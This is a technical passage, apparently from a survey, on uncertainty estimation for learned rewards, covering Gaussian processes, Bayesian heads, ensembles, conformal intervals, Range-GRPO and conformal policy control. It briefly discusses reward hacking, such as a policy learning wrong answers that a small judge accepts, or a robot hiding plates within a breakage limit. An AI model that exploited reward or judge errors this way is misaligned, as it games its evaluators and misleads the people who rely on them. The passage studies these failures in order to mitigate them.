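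The robot learned a good grasp in all three trials, each of 150 attempts. The expert rated six attempts (4 percent) in the first trial, 12 (8 percent) in the second and 27 (18 percent) in the third. In the third trial, a thumb joint failed after about 80 attempts. The robot had to learn a different grasp, which produced unfamiliar forces, and the program requested more ratings.

A hand-written reward for total grip force also taught the robot to lift the box, but not to keep it upright. The learned reward transferred to another object, a wooden pestle. In a single trial, the robot learned to grasp the pestle reliably using only the ratings from the first box trial.

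These low numbers depended on having few inputs. In a simulated reaching task, Daniel and colleagues also fitted a Gaussian process directly to the 100 numbers that controlled the arm's movement. This approach found no good solution within 50 ratings and did significantly worse than their method, which predicted the reward from the arm's five joint positions. The two approaches also searched for better movements in different ways, so the number of inputs may not explain the whole difference. For the kitchen robot, fingertip forces alone would miss most of what the expert cares about.

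### Fifteen comparisons for a golf shot

A Gaussian process can also learn from comparisons. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, use a model in which a person prefers A to B with probability

Φ((f(A) − f(B)) / √2σ)

where f is the reward and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Because the answers are choices and not numbers, the posterior is no longer exactly normal. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a normal distribution that has the same peak and the same curvature there. The method also fixes the reward at zero for one reference point, since comparisons leave its level open.

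Ten people each assigned scores from 2 to 9 to eight targets in a version of mini-golf, then taught a robot arm to play it. The robot did not know the scores or where the targets were. It predicted the reward from the speed and angle of the shot, and each method learned from 15 comparisons per person.

| Reward model | Choice of comparisons | Accuracy on new comparisons | Rating of the robot's best shot, 1 to 9 |
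|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | Most informative | 0.74 | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process | Random | 0.62 | 5.1 |
| Linear | Most informative | 0.62 | 3.4 |

The linear model failed because its reward is always highest at the edge of the possible speeds and angles, whereas some people's favorite target was in the middle. The differences from the best method were statistically significant, but each person answered only five test comparisons, so the accuracy gap comes from about six answers out of 50. The ratings are clearer evidence that the learned rewards led to different behavior.

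In simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, a linear model learned faster than a Gaussian process when the true reward was linear, though the Gaussian process could eventually match it. In the simulations in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), the linear model's error in predicting preferences never fell below 10 percent, while the Gaussian process kept improving.

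The approach is still used where a few numbers can describe the behavior. *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026) uses comparisons and a Laplace approximation to tune an exoskeleton to its wearer. *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (2026) describes Gaussian processes for both scores and comparisons, which would help if the kitchen expert found some episodes easier to compare than to score. But someone still has to design the features, as Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge.

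### A Bayesian layer on a pretrained network

A pretrained encoder can supply the features instead. Bayesian linear regression keeps the ridge head and adds a distribution over its weights. If each weight has a normal prior with mean zero and variance σ²/λ, the ridge solution is the posterior mean. The predicted reward of an episode with features φ then has variance

u² = σ² φᵀ (ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹ φ

where each row of Φ contains the features of one labeled episode. An ensemble of linear heads with random prior functions approximates the same uncertainty by sampling, but here one formula gives it exactly. The model is also a Gaussian process with kernel (σ²/λ)φᵀφ′. With 1,000 features and 40 labels, the engineers can therefore invert a 40 × 40 matrix instead of a 1,000 × 1,000 one.

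λ affects the uncertainty more than the prediction. With σ = 0.1 and λ = 1, the wet cloth, which appears in no labeled episode, adds a standard deviation of 0.1 that comes entirely from the prior. If the engineers think the cloth could easily change the score by 0.3, they need λ = (0.1/0.3)² = 0.11. Cross-validation on the 40 episodes can't find this value because none of them contains the cloth.

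For a head with a sigmoid output and log-loss, the Laplace approximation gives a similar formula. Before the sigmoid, the prediction has variance φᵀH⁻¹φ, with

H = Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) φᵢφᵢᵀ + λI

where pᵢ is the predicted score of labeled episode i. This formula treats every label as a yes-or-no outcome, which at p = 0.5 has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the labels are graded scores with a noise of only 0.1, the estimated uncertainty is about five times too large wherever there are plenty of labels. The kitchen engineers can avoid this by using squared error for the Bayesian head.

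The Laplace approximation is rarely feasible for a whole network, because the number of entries in H is the square of the number of weights. Cercola and colleagues therefore apply it only to the last layer of a reward model built on a language model. This layer has about 512 weights, so H has about 262,000 entries, regardless of the number of labels.

Zhou and Biyik model uncertainty in more of the network than its output layer. They first train the network on a few comparisons and find the 200 directions in which its weights moved most. They keep a normal distribution over positions along those directions and update it after each new comparison. Training took about a fifth as long as training an ensemble of five. On the one task where they measured calibration, this method's predicted probabilities were closest to the observed frequencies, but it came second to an ensemble on the Brier score,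 the average squared error of those probabilities. For tasks with images, they used pretrained features because the method is too slow with raw pixels.

### What the variance formula leaves out

A Bayesian output layer treats the encoder's features as exact. More labels therefore shrink its uncertainty, u², even for an episode with a cracked glass that the encoder cannot detect, but the error in the predicted reward remains.

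An error of size δ in the features can change the predicted reward by up to δ‖θ‖, where θ is the list of head weights, and the formula for u² has no term for this. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats errors in the head weights and in the features separately for language models. For an answer that scores above average, it calculates how far the weights would have to move before the answer fell below average, then does the same for the features.

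The Laplace approximation can also be extended into the network through low-rank adapters. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) gives the output variance as JΣJᵀ, where Σ is the estimated covariance of the adapter weights and J measures how strongly the output depends on each weight. This variance covers uncertainty about how the labels should change the features, but the method can't recover information missing from the image. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) reports that earlier work used this kind of uncertainty to reduce overoptimization when a language model picks the best of several answers.

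### Ensembles and Bayesian heads compared

Most studies of reward models that estimate their own uncertainty use a single method. *RewardUQ*, from February 2026, compares four methods on language models. It starts from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights and Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion. The Skywork models are Qwen3 models already tuned on about 26 million comparisons. The researchers trained each method on three datasets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons and tested it on a separate benchmark, RewardBench.

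They gave every answer an interval around its predicted reward and counted a comparison of two answers as confident if the intervals did not overlap. Their ranking score rises with confident correct predictions and falls with confident wrong ones.

| Method | Source of the uncertainty | Largest network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian linear head | Laplace approximation on one layer | 32 billion | Best ranking score in most settings |
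| Ensemble of heads | 20 small networks on frozen features | 32 billion | Better than the Bayesian head on the smallest dataset |
| Ensemble of adapters | 8 low-rank adapters | 4 billion | Better than both methods above when starting from plain Qwen3 |
| Dropout | 20 random masks on a tuned model | 4 billion | Better than both frozen-feature methods when starting from plain Qwen3 |

No method was best everywhere, and the network's size and starting point affected the results most. The Bayesian head and the ensemble of heads gained the most from starting with a Skywork model, because they can't change the features they receive. The gains in ranking score shrank as the networks grew, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

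The methods were similarly well calibrated. Their predicted probabilities differed from observed frequencies by less than 0.10 on average, and their interval bounds fell on the wrong side of those frequencies by less than 0.04 on average. The second result is weaker evidence for the uncertainty estimates than it seems. Intervals wide enough to include every probability would have an error of zero. Intervals of zero width would have half the first error, or less than 0.05, because the test counts every comparison in both directions.

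The intervals also differed in width, extending half a standard deviation to each side for the Bayesian head and two standard deviations for both the ensemble of heads and dropout. To save computation, *RewardUQ* also leaves out the factors in H that correspond to p(1 − p). Since these are at most 0.25, the standard deviation is too small by a factor of at least two where there are many labels. The good results therefore don't show that the standard deviation from a Bayesian head is correct as it stands.

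With 40 labels instead of 62,000, the prior has much more influence on the uncertainty, so the ranking of the four methods may not carry over. The effect of the starting network is more likely to carry over, because a predictor with fewer labels depends even more on its features. The kitchen engineers could try taking φ from each of two networks, a robot reward model such as Robometer and a general image encoder. A Bayesian head and an ensemble of heads each take seconds to fit on either set of features, so the engineers can compare all four combinations on held-out scores.

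## Conformal intervals for predicted rewards

Ensembles and Bayesian heads can both give the wrong uncertainty, for instance 0.07 when the typical error is 0.14. Conformal prediction instead uses measured errors to set an interval around each predicted reward, so that the interval contains the expert's score with a chosen probability. This holds even if the predictor is poor, and for any distribution of its errors. The method needs labeled episodes that were not used to fit the predictor, and the kitchen engineers have 20 of these in their calibration set.

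### Split conformal prediction

The most widely used version is split conformal prediction. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives a general recipe, which takes four steps for the kitchen scores.

1. Run the finished predictor on the n calibration episodes and compute each error eᵢ = |yᵢ − R̂(τᵢ)|.
2. Choose the share α of episodes that the intervals may miss. (This α has nothing to do with the penalty strength of earlier sections.) For 90 percent coverage, α is 0.1.
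3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. Give every new episode the interval from R̂(τ) − q to R̂(τ) + q.

With 20 calibration episodes, 21 × 0.9 is 18.9, so q is the 19th smallest error. If that error is 0.3, an episode with a predicted score of 0.6 gets an interval from 0.3 to 0.9. One with a predicted score of 0.9 gets 0.6 to 1, because the scale ends at 1.

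The proof assumes only that the calibration episodes and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. The new episode's error is then equally likely to take any of the 21 ranks among all the errors. It is no larger than q if it is among the 19 smallest, which has a probability of 19/21, or about 90.5 percent.

The required rank can't be higher than the number of calibration episodes, so 90 percent coverage needs at least 9 episodes, 95 percent at least 19 and 99 percent at least 99. With fewer, the interval is unbounded, which for a kitchen score means it covers the whole range from 0 to 1.

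The 90.5 percent probability is an average over possible calibration sets, and the engineers have only one. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) uses the classical result that coverage for a fixed calibration set follows a beta distribution, which here is Beta(19, 2). Its standard deviation is 6 percentage points, and the true coverage has a 7 percent chance of being below 80 percent. With 500 calibration episodes, the standard deviation would be 1.3 points. To be 95 percent sure of at least 90 percent coverage, the engineers would need 29 calibration episodes and would have to use the largest error as q.

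The interval is meant to contain the score the expert would write down, so its width has to account for the expert's inconsistency. If the expert's scores have normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, even a perfect predictor's interval needs a half-width of about 0.16 for 90 percent coverage.

So far every episode gets the same half-width. To vary it, the engineers can divide each calibration error by the ensemble's disagreement u before sorting, and use R̂(τ) ± q·u(τ) as the interval. If q is 2.5, an episode with u = 0.04 gets a half-width of 0.10 and one with u = 0.16 gets 0.40. The coverage guarantee stays the same. Adding a small constant to u prevents zero-width intervals when all members agree.

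### Single episodes and selected episodes

Intervals that cover 90 percent of scores on average can miss every score for a rare kind of episode. If wine glasses appear in 1 percent of the recordings, the intervals could miss the score of every wine-glass episode and still cover 90 percent overall.

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) prove in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that if a method guarantees 90 percent coverage for every possible input, whatever the data look like, its intervals must include each possible score at least 90 percent of the time. This holds when the inputs vary continuously, as camera images practically do. A method with this guarantee is no more useful than one that gives the full range of scores, from 0 to 1, nine times in ten and an empty interval otherwise.

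Coverage can be guaranteed for each of a few groups by computing a separate q from each group's calibration episodes. Each group needs 9 episodes for 90 percent coverage, so the kitchen's 20 are enough for two groups. These could be episodes with few dishes and episodes with many, but episodes with wine glasses are too rare to form a group.

The guarantee also fails for episodes selected for their high predicted scores, because selection favors overestimates. In the earlier example of 100 equally good candidates and errors with a standard deviation of 0.15, an interval with a half-width of 0.25 contains the true reward for 90 percent of the candidates, but for the top-rated one less than 1 percent of the time.

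One remedy, which Angelopoulos and colleagues describe, is to compute q only from the calibration episodes that the same selection rule would pick. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) extends this to rules such as taking the K best candidates, and applies it to drug discovery. This remedy requires a larger calibration set. If one episode in ten passes the rule, about two of the kitchen's 20 remain, and the engineers would need about 90 calibration episodes to keep the necessary 9.

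### Training the policy breaks exchangeability

The calibration episodes come from the old policy. Once training changes the policy, new episodes are not exchangeable with them, so the proof above no longer applies.

Suppose the robot sometimes rushes, and rushed episodes are harder to score, so the intervals cover 95 percent of careful episodes but 45 percent of rushed ones. If the old policy rushes 10 percent of the time, overall coverage is 90 percent. If training raises the share of rushed episodes to 80 percent, coverage falls to 55 percent, even though the predictor and its errors on each kind of episode are unchanged.

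Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* that the dependence between successive time steps is another obstacle in reinforcement learning. The engineers should therefore calibrate on whole episodes, just as they split the data by episode.

### Weighting the calibration errors

If the new policy produces some kinds of episode more often than the old one did, the errors on those episodes should count for more. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) does this with the density ratio

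w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

where p_new(x) and p_old(x) are how often the new and old policies produce an episode with features x. Calibration episode i gets the share wᵢ / (Σⱼ wⱼ + w_new) of the total weight, where w_new is the weight of the episode that needs an interval. The remaining share goes to an infinite error, which stands for the new episode's unknown one. The half-width is the smallest q for which the calibration errors up to q hold at least 90 percent of the weight. With equal weights, each of the 20 errors holds 1/21, and q is again the 19th smallest.

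The guarantee allows the mix of episodes to change, but the distribution of scores for episodes with given features x must stay the same. This condition holds if x includes everything the expert sees and the expert scores consistently. It can fail if x comes from an encoder that doesn't detect cracked glasses, because the new policy may crack more of them while producing the same features.

Even exact ratios can leave very little data. Suppose 2 of the 20 calibration episodes resemble the new policy's behavior and have a weight of 10, while the other 18 have a weight of 0.1. A common measure of how much data remains, which *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) also describes, is the effective sample size

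(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ² = 21.8² / 200.18 ≈ 2.4

A new episode with a weight of 10 brings the total weight to 31.8. The calibration episodes account for only 69 percent of that, so the interval is unbounded. A new episode with a weight of 0.1 gets a finite interval, but its half-width is at least the larger of the errors on the two heavy episodes, and the other 18 labels hardly affect it. For 90 percent coverage, an episode gets a finite interval only if its weight is at most a ninth of the calibration episodes' combined weight, so the intervals for the episodes most typical of the new policy tend to become unbounded first.

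Long episodes make the weights more extreme. The ratio for a whole episode is the product of π_new(a|s)/π_old(a|s) over its steps, because the environment responds to an action the same way whichever policy chose it. Over 400 steps, a ratio of 1.01 at every step gives a product of 54, and a ratio of 0.99 gives 0.018. Taufiq (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*, develops conformal intervals for a new policy's outcomes in problems with a single decision. These problems involve no such product, but the ratios still become extreme when the two policies differ greatly. Gan and colleagues avoid the product by weighting single steps. They combine a few observed rewards with a learned estimate of the rest, so they need rewards during the episode, which the kitchen expert does not give.

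Another way to estimate the weights is to train a classifier to tell new episodes from old ones, using a few features and no scores. If it was trained on equal numbers of both and gives an episode an 80 percent chance of being new, that episode's weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) shows that estimated weights can make coverage less variable than the true weights do, if the estimate uses the calibration episodes' features. That result is for large samples, so it is only weak evidence about what happens with 20 episodes.

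Capping the weights makes the intervals narrower and more stable but can reduce coverage where the cap applies. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives a way to choose the cap while keeping a guarantee. It also shows that the largest weight alone is a misleading measure of difficulty. In one example, the weight is 21 in a small region and 0.99 elsewhere, and guarantees based on the maximum are as weak as if the calibration set were 21 times smaller. But because the uncapped weights must average 1 over the old cases, that region can hold only about 1 in 2,000 of them, and the effective sample size is still about four fifths of the original.

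Weights cannot help with behavior the old policy never showed. If no recording contains the robot sweeping dishes onto the floor, there is no error from that behavior to weight more heavily.

### Group-relative policy optimization

Two methods from 2026 use conformal intervals inside policy training. Both train language models and build on group-relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For each question, or prompt, the policy writes a group of G answers, often eight. A reward model or a checking program gives answer i a reward rᵢ, and GRPO computes its advantage as

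Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

where r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. The group mean replaces the critic, so there is no second network to train. If all answers get the same reward, the advantages are zero and the prompt teaches the policy nothing.

An answer consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and all its tokens share its advantage. Let ρ be a token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the policy wrote the answer. GRPO maximizes the average of

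min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

minus a KL penalty for moving away from a reference policy. With ε = 0.2, once a token in a good answer has become 20 percent more likely, raising its probability further gains nothing in that update. A variant called Dr.GRPO leaves out the division by σ and a correction for answer length, so its advantage is rᵢ − r̄.

Because the rewards are relative, one wrong reward affects the whole group. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* with four answers to a request for a brief, practical tip. A helpful answer gets a reward of 8, while a long one full of buzzwords gets 20. The mean is 9, so the helpful answer has an advantage of −0.15 and the bad one has +1.66, and training then discourages the helpful answer.

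### Rescaling by interval width

Pan and colleagues' method, UARM, gives uncertain answers less influence. Its reward model outputs quantiles, such as the values that the true reward should fall below 10, 20 or 30 percent of the time, and UARM uses the median as the reward. A conformal step on held-out labels then determines how many gaps between neighboring quantiles an interval must include for 90 percent coverage.

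UARM converts the width of answer i's interval into a noise variance nᵢ² by dividing it by 1.645 and squaring. It subtracts the average noise variance from the variance of the group's rewards to get a signal variance s², which it keeps slightly above zero. The advantage becomes

Aᵢ = [s² / (s² + nᵢ²)] · (rᵢ − r̄) / s

If the errors are normal, the noise estimate should be half the interval's width divided by 1.645. Using the full width doubles the estimate.

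The formula reduces the bad answer's influence but doesn't change the group mean. In the example, the variance of the four rewards is about 44. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 12 for the bad answer and 1 for the other three. The bad answer's advantage falls from 1.66 to about 0.2, as intended. But the helpful answer is still below the mean of 9, and because s is much smaller than σ, its advantage goes from −0.15 to about −0.33, so training discourages it more strongly than before.

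Pan and colleagues tested only the reward predictions, leaving tests of policy training and the effect of distribution shift on the intervals to future work. On three datasets of rated answers, they measured how much of the variance in the ratings each method explained on the half of the test answers where its predictions were most certain. UARM explained 54, 79 and 99 percent, compared with 53, 77 and 96 percent for the best competing method on each dataset. A model without uncertainty estimates, tested on a random half, explained 36, 56 and 85 percent. Because both the predictions and the selected half differed between methods, the scores reflect the quality of both the predictions and the uncertainty estimates.

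### Range-GRPO

*Range-GRPO* (Lee, Noh and colleagues, October 2026) addresses both problems. It updates the intervals as the policy changes, and it can change the sign of an advantage as well as its size. The method has five steps and uses labels for some prompts and intervals for the rest.

1. A language model that stays fixed throughout, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, acts as a judge. It sees a prompt with eight answers and rates each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on five points. Three are whether it can verify the answer, whether the reasoning supports it, and whether it meets the requirements. The other two measure how many of the other answers agree. These five ratings are the judge state.
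2. A small model made of decision trees learns to predict from the judge state whether an answer is correct, using labeled prompts.
3. On other labeled prompts, the method records the errors of these predictions. It divides each error by a factor that is small when the prediction is near 0 or 1, so confident predictions get narrower intervals.
4. At every update on unlabeled prompts, the current policy answers a separate set of unlabeled prompts. A classifier compares the judge states of these answers with those from step 2, and its output provides new density ratios for the errors from step 3.
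5. Each new answer to an unlabeled prompt gets a 90 percent interval, cut off at 0 and 1. The method compares the intervals in pairs to compute advantages for training.

If answer i's interval has midpoint cᵢ and half-width hᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (1/G) Σⱼ ωᵢⱼ (cᵢ − cⱼ), with ωᵢⱼ = λ / (hᵢ + hⱼ + λ)

A comparison gets less weight if either interval is wide, and λ sets how much less. If all the intervals have zero width, every ω is 1 and the formula gives the Dr.GRPO advantage.

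In the paper's example, with λ = 1, three answers have intervals of 0.30 to 1.00, 0.50 to 0.56 and 0.40 to 0.46, and true rewards of 0.54, 0.56 and 0.40. The second answer is the best, but Dr.GRPO gives it an advantage of −0.007 because its midpoint of 0.53 is below the average midpoint. Range-GRPO raises this to +0.002 by giving less weight to the second answer's comparison with the uncertain first answer. UARM can't change the sign, because it multiplies each advantage by a positive number. Range-GRPO's correction is small, though, and the first answer still has by far the largest advantage, 0.082 compared with 0.113 under Dr.GRPO.

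With λ = 1, the weights can only vary between 0.5 and 1, since no half-width exceeds 0.5. Using the midpoint as the reward also causes a problem when the calibration data provide no information about an answer. That answer gets the interval from 0 to 1, with a midpoint of 0.5. If the other seven answers in its group have intervals from 0 to 0.2, its advantage is +0.22, so training encourages it. Using the lower end of each interval as the reward would remove this advantage.

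### Results on a toy task and on reasoning benchmarks

The toy task tests the advantage formulas under controlled conditions. GPT-2-small, an early language model, had to pick one word out of ten. The reward depended on the word's place in a ranking based mainly on length, and the prompt did not explain this ranking. Lee and colleagues used 200 labeled prompts to fit and calibrate the intervals and 1,000 unlabeled prompts for training and reweighting. All methods built their intervals the same way.

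Averaged over three runs, Range-GRPO picked the top word 39.4 percent of the time, compared with 31.8 percent for Dr.GRPO on midpoints, 30.3 percent for Dr.GRPO on lower ends and 20.4 percent for UARM. The standard deviations were 4 to 14 points, so the lead over UARM is fairly clear, but the lead over Dr.GRPO on midpoints could be chance. The intervals covered the true reward 93 percent of the time over all of training, which suggests that the reweighting worked as the policy changed. Coverage could still be much lower for the highest-rated answers, because 93 percent is an average.

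For the main test, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 1,024 labeled mathematics prompts and 1,024 unlabeled prompts from MMLU-Pro, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. They used 768 of the labeled prompts to train the policy directly, 160 to fit the correctness predictor and 96 for calibration. They used 928 of the unlabeled prompts to train the policy and took answers to the other 96 for reweighting. They trained for ten passes over the labeled prompts, then five over both kinds. The table includes their own rerun of TraPO, which scores unlabeled questions by the consistency of the model's answers.

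| Training | Mathematics, average accuracy | Other subjects, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0% | 15.4% |
| UARM | 39.1% | 50.0% |
| TraPO | 40.6% | 52.9% |
| Range-GRPO | 42.7% | 56.6% |
| Labels for all 2,048 prompts | 41.9% | 57.8% |

Range-GRPO performed nearly as well as training with twice as many labels, and it was the best of the methods with partial labels on eight of nine benchmarks. It generated 18 percent fewer responses than TraPO, counting the judge's outputs. But each result comes from a single training run. Lee and colleagues also chose which version of each policy to keep by its accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks, so the results on other subjects are better evidence.

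The table also can't show which part of the method helped. The UARM run used a different reward model, no reweighting and a learning rate a third as high, so the pairwise formula is only one of several differences. An example from the training logs suggests the formula's effect can be slight. For one correct answer, the formula changed the advantage from about −0.002 to +0.003, while six other correct answers in the group had midpoint advantages of about +0.11.

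### When the judge states change their meaning

The reweighting in Range-GRPO corrects for differences between labeled and unlabeled answers in how often each judge state occurs. It assumes that answers with the same judge state are about equally likely to be correct in both sets. This is doubtful because the labeled prompts are mathematics and the unlabeled ones cover many subjects. A small judge may be right 90 percent of the time when it marks a calculation as verified, but less often on questions about law or history.

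Training can weaken the assumption further. If the policy learns to write wrong answers that the judge accepts, the judge states resemble those for correct answers, and the intervals stay high and narrow. The two agreement ratings have a similar weakness, because they rise when the policy gives the same wrong answer eight times. The classifier takes only judge states as input, so it can't detect either change, and detecting them requires true labels for some of the new answers.

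Lee and colleagues also depart from the theory in two smaller ways. They cap the density ratios at their 95th percentile, which keeps the intervals stable but gives up the exact guarantee. Their 768 calibration answers come from 96 prompts, and answers to the same prompt tend to be right or wrong together, so the set contains less information than 768 independent answers would.

In the kitchen example, the judge state might be a short list of facts, such as how many dishes are left on the table and whether anything is on the floor. With so few features, the engineers could estimate density ratios from unlabeled episodes. But a list that leaves out cracked glasses would fail in the same way as an encoder that misses them.

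### Limiting the policy instead of widening the interval

When a new policy moves far from the calibration data, honest intervals become too wide to use. *Conformal Policy Control*, published in March 2026 by Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, instead uses the calibration data to decide how far the policy may move. It starts from a safe policy π₀, a new policy π that promises more reward, and a loss that the user wants to keep below α on average, such as the share of episodes in which something breaks. The policy that runs is

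π_β(a|x) ∝ min(π(a|x), β·π₀(a|x))

where x is the situation or prompt. A very small β gives back the safe policy and a very large one gives the new policy. The method tries increasing values of β. For each, it weights the losses in the safe policy's data by density ratios and adds the worst possible loss for one unseen case. It stops at the last β before this estimate exceeds α.

Suppose the safe kitchen policy grabs dishes quickly in 10 percent of episodes and carefully in the rest, and the new policy grabs quickly in 80 percent. The robot breaks something in 20 percent of quick episodes and never in careful ones. If the engineers accept breakage in 10 percent of episodes, the robot could grab quickly in half of all episodes, which corresponds to β = 2.

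The data allow less than that. With 20 calibration episodes, two of them quick and none with a breakage, the largest permitted share of quick episodes is 22 percent, because the one unseen case counts as a breakage with a high weight. With 200 episodes, 20 of them quick and four of those with a breakage, the limit is 41 percent. Twenty episodes are too few to certify a tolerance below 1/21, or 4.8 percent, even for the safe policy.

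Prinster and colleagues prove that the average loss stays below α plus a term that depends on how much β would change if one calibration example were replaced. The proof assumes that the safe policy meets the limit and that the mix of situations stays the same. It also uses exact weights, which take too much computation, so the experiments approximate them.

In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for simulated protein design. Without control, more than 80 percent of its proposals were soon infeasible. The method kept the infeasible share near the chosen limit. With limits above 60 percent, the search found slightly better sequences than it did without control, probably because it wasted fewer trials. In another experiment, a program chose which data points to label for three prediction tasks. The method held constraint violations to the chosen limit of 20 percent, and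 in some cases the predictor was more accurate than one trained without the limit.

The calibration uses observed losses, not a reward predictor, so a policy can't get around the limit by exploiting a predictor's errors. It can still exploit those errors within the limit, in ways the chosen loss doesn't measure. For example, a limit on breakage doesn't stop the robot from hiding plates on a chair.

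The method is also easier to apply to text than to a robot. To sample from π_β, a program draws an output from one of the two policies and accepts or rejects it according to the density ratio. The program can discard a language model's rejected answer before anyone reads it, but it can't undo an episode in which a robot broke a plate. The kitchen engineers would have to apply the limit to a plan before the robot carries it out, or to each action separately, in which case the ratios again multiply over 400 steps.

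## Choosing between pessimistic and optimistic rewards

An ensemble, a Bayesian output layer or a conformal interval gives two numbers for each episode, an estimated score R̂ and an uncertainty u. The policy algorithm takes only one number as the reward, so the engineers have to decide whether uncertainty should lower the reward, raise it or leave it unchanged.

A pessimistic reward, or lower confidence bound, is

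R̂ − βu

and an optimistic reward, or upper confidence bound, is

R̂ + βu

where β ≥ 0 sets how much the uncertainty counts. With an ensemble, the engineers can also use the lowest score that any member gives. Thompson sampling is a fourth option, in which they draw one member at random and use its scores as the reward for a while.

### Five predictors and two episodes

Suppose five predictors give kitchen episode A scores of 0.90, 0.85, 0.95, 0.40 and 0.90, and episode B scores of 0.72, 0.70, 0.74, 0.71 and 0.73. The standard deviation is 0.226 for A and 0.016 for B.

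| Reward | Episode A | Episode B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.72 | A |
| Mean plus one standard deviation | 1.03 | 0.74 | A |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 0.57 | 0.70 | B |
| Lowest member | 0.40 | 0.70 | B |
| Mean minus half the variance | 0.77 | 0.72 | A |
| One random member | 0.40 to 0.95 | 0.70 to 0.74 | A, four times in five |

B overtakes A once β exceeds 0.08/(0.226 − 0.016), or about 0.38. We can't tell from the five numbers alone whether the fourth predictor is wrong about A or is the only one that detected a cracked glass.

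Taking the ensemble minimum doesn't require choosing β, but the number of members implicitly sets it. For normally distributed predictions, the lowest of five is on average about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of twenty about 1.9. Adding members therefore makes the minimum more pessimistic, even if the predictions are no less certain.

The effect of a variance penalty depends on the scale of the scores. In the example, B overtakes A when the multiple of the variance exceeds 1.6. If the expert scored from 0 to 10 instead, the switch would come at 0.16, because multiplying the scores by 10 multiplies the variance by 100. A multiple from another experiment therefore can't be reused without knowing the scale of that experiment's scores. A multiple of the standard deviation doesn't have this problem.

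Thompson sampling works only if the policy trains on the same ensemble member long enough to adapt to it. If a newly drawn member scores each episode in every update, the draws average out and the policy learns from the ensemble's mean reward with some extra noise.

### Why pessimism suits fixed data

Suppose no more labels will come, and the true score R of every option lies within βu of its estimate. If the engineers choose the option with the highest lower bound, then

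R(chosen) ≥ R̂(chosen) − βu(chosen) ≥ R̂(best) − βu(best) ≥ R(best) − 2βu(best)

If the engineers choose by the pessimistic estimate, the loss is at most 2βu(best), however uncertain the predictor is about the robot's other options. If they choose by the plain estimate, the loss can reach βu(best) + βu(chosen), and the second term may be large because selection favors options with large errors.

The same argument extends to policies that act over many steps. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) also proves a limit for any offline algorithm. The proof constructs two problems that are hard to distinguish using the recordings, each with a different best first action. Every algorithm falls short on at least one of them by at least a constant times 1/√n, where n is the number of recordings that contain that problem's best first action. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty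 Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, prove a guarantee with the same rate for choosing among a language model's answers by their lower bounds. The expected loss shrinks as 1/√n, where n is now the number of comparisons, and depends on how well those comparisons cover the best answers.

These are worst-case arguments, but a penalty can also raise the average score. An estimate with a large error should move further towards the average than one with a small error. If true scores average 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the errors are as large as the disagreement, the shrinkage formula from the section on exploitation gives A an expected true score of 0.65 and B one of 0.72, so B is the better choice even for engineers who care only about the average.

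That reason no longer applies if the estimates have already been shrunk correctly. The posterior mean of a Gaussian process with a suitable prior, for example, is already closer to the average when uncertainty is high. Subtracting βu as well gives up some expected reward to protect against bad outcomes, which may be worthwhile if a bad outcome means broken glass on the floor.

### Pessimistic labels for unlabeled recordings

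Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, apply pessimism to the problem of the kitchen engineers. They fit an ensemble to the labeled steps and give each unlabeled step the reward

max(R̂ − ku, 0)

Setting k = 0 gives plain imputation. A very large k sets every uncertain reward to zero, as in Yu and colleagues' zero-filling. A moderate k falls between the two.

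Hu and colleagues prove a two-term bound on the policy's loss, like the linear bound in the section on imputed rewards. More recordings, labeled or not, shrink the first term. The second term depends only on the number and coverage of the labeled steps, and it halves when the number of labeled steps quadruples.

The next table shows results for two of the simulated runners, each with 50,000 labeled steps and 100,000 unlabeled ones. Each score is the average of five runs, all using IQL.

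| Runner, labeled and unlabeled data | Zeros | Plain predictions | Pessimistic predictions | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium and medium | 58.7 | 64.8 | 73.9 | 66.3 |
| Hopper, expert and random | 53.3 | 27.9 | 42.7 | 18.1 |
| Hopper, random and expert | 4.3 | 84.7 | 92.3 | 40.1 |
| Walker2d, medium and medium | 70.8 | 71.4 | 76.1 | 74.6 |
| Walker2d, expert and random | 25.7 | 2.7 | 39.5 | 22.6 |
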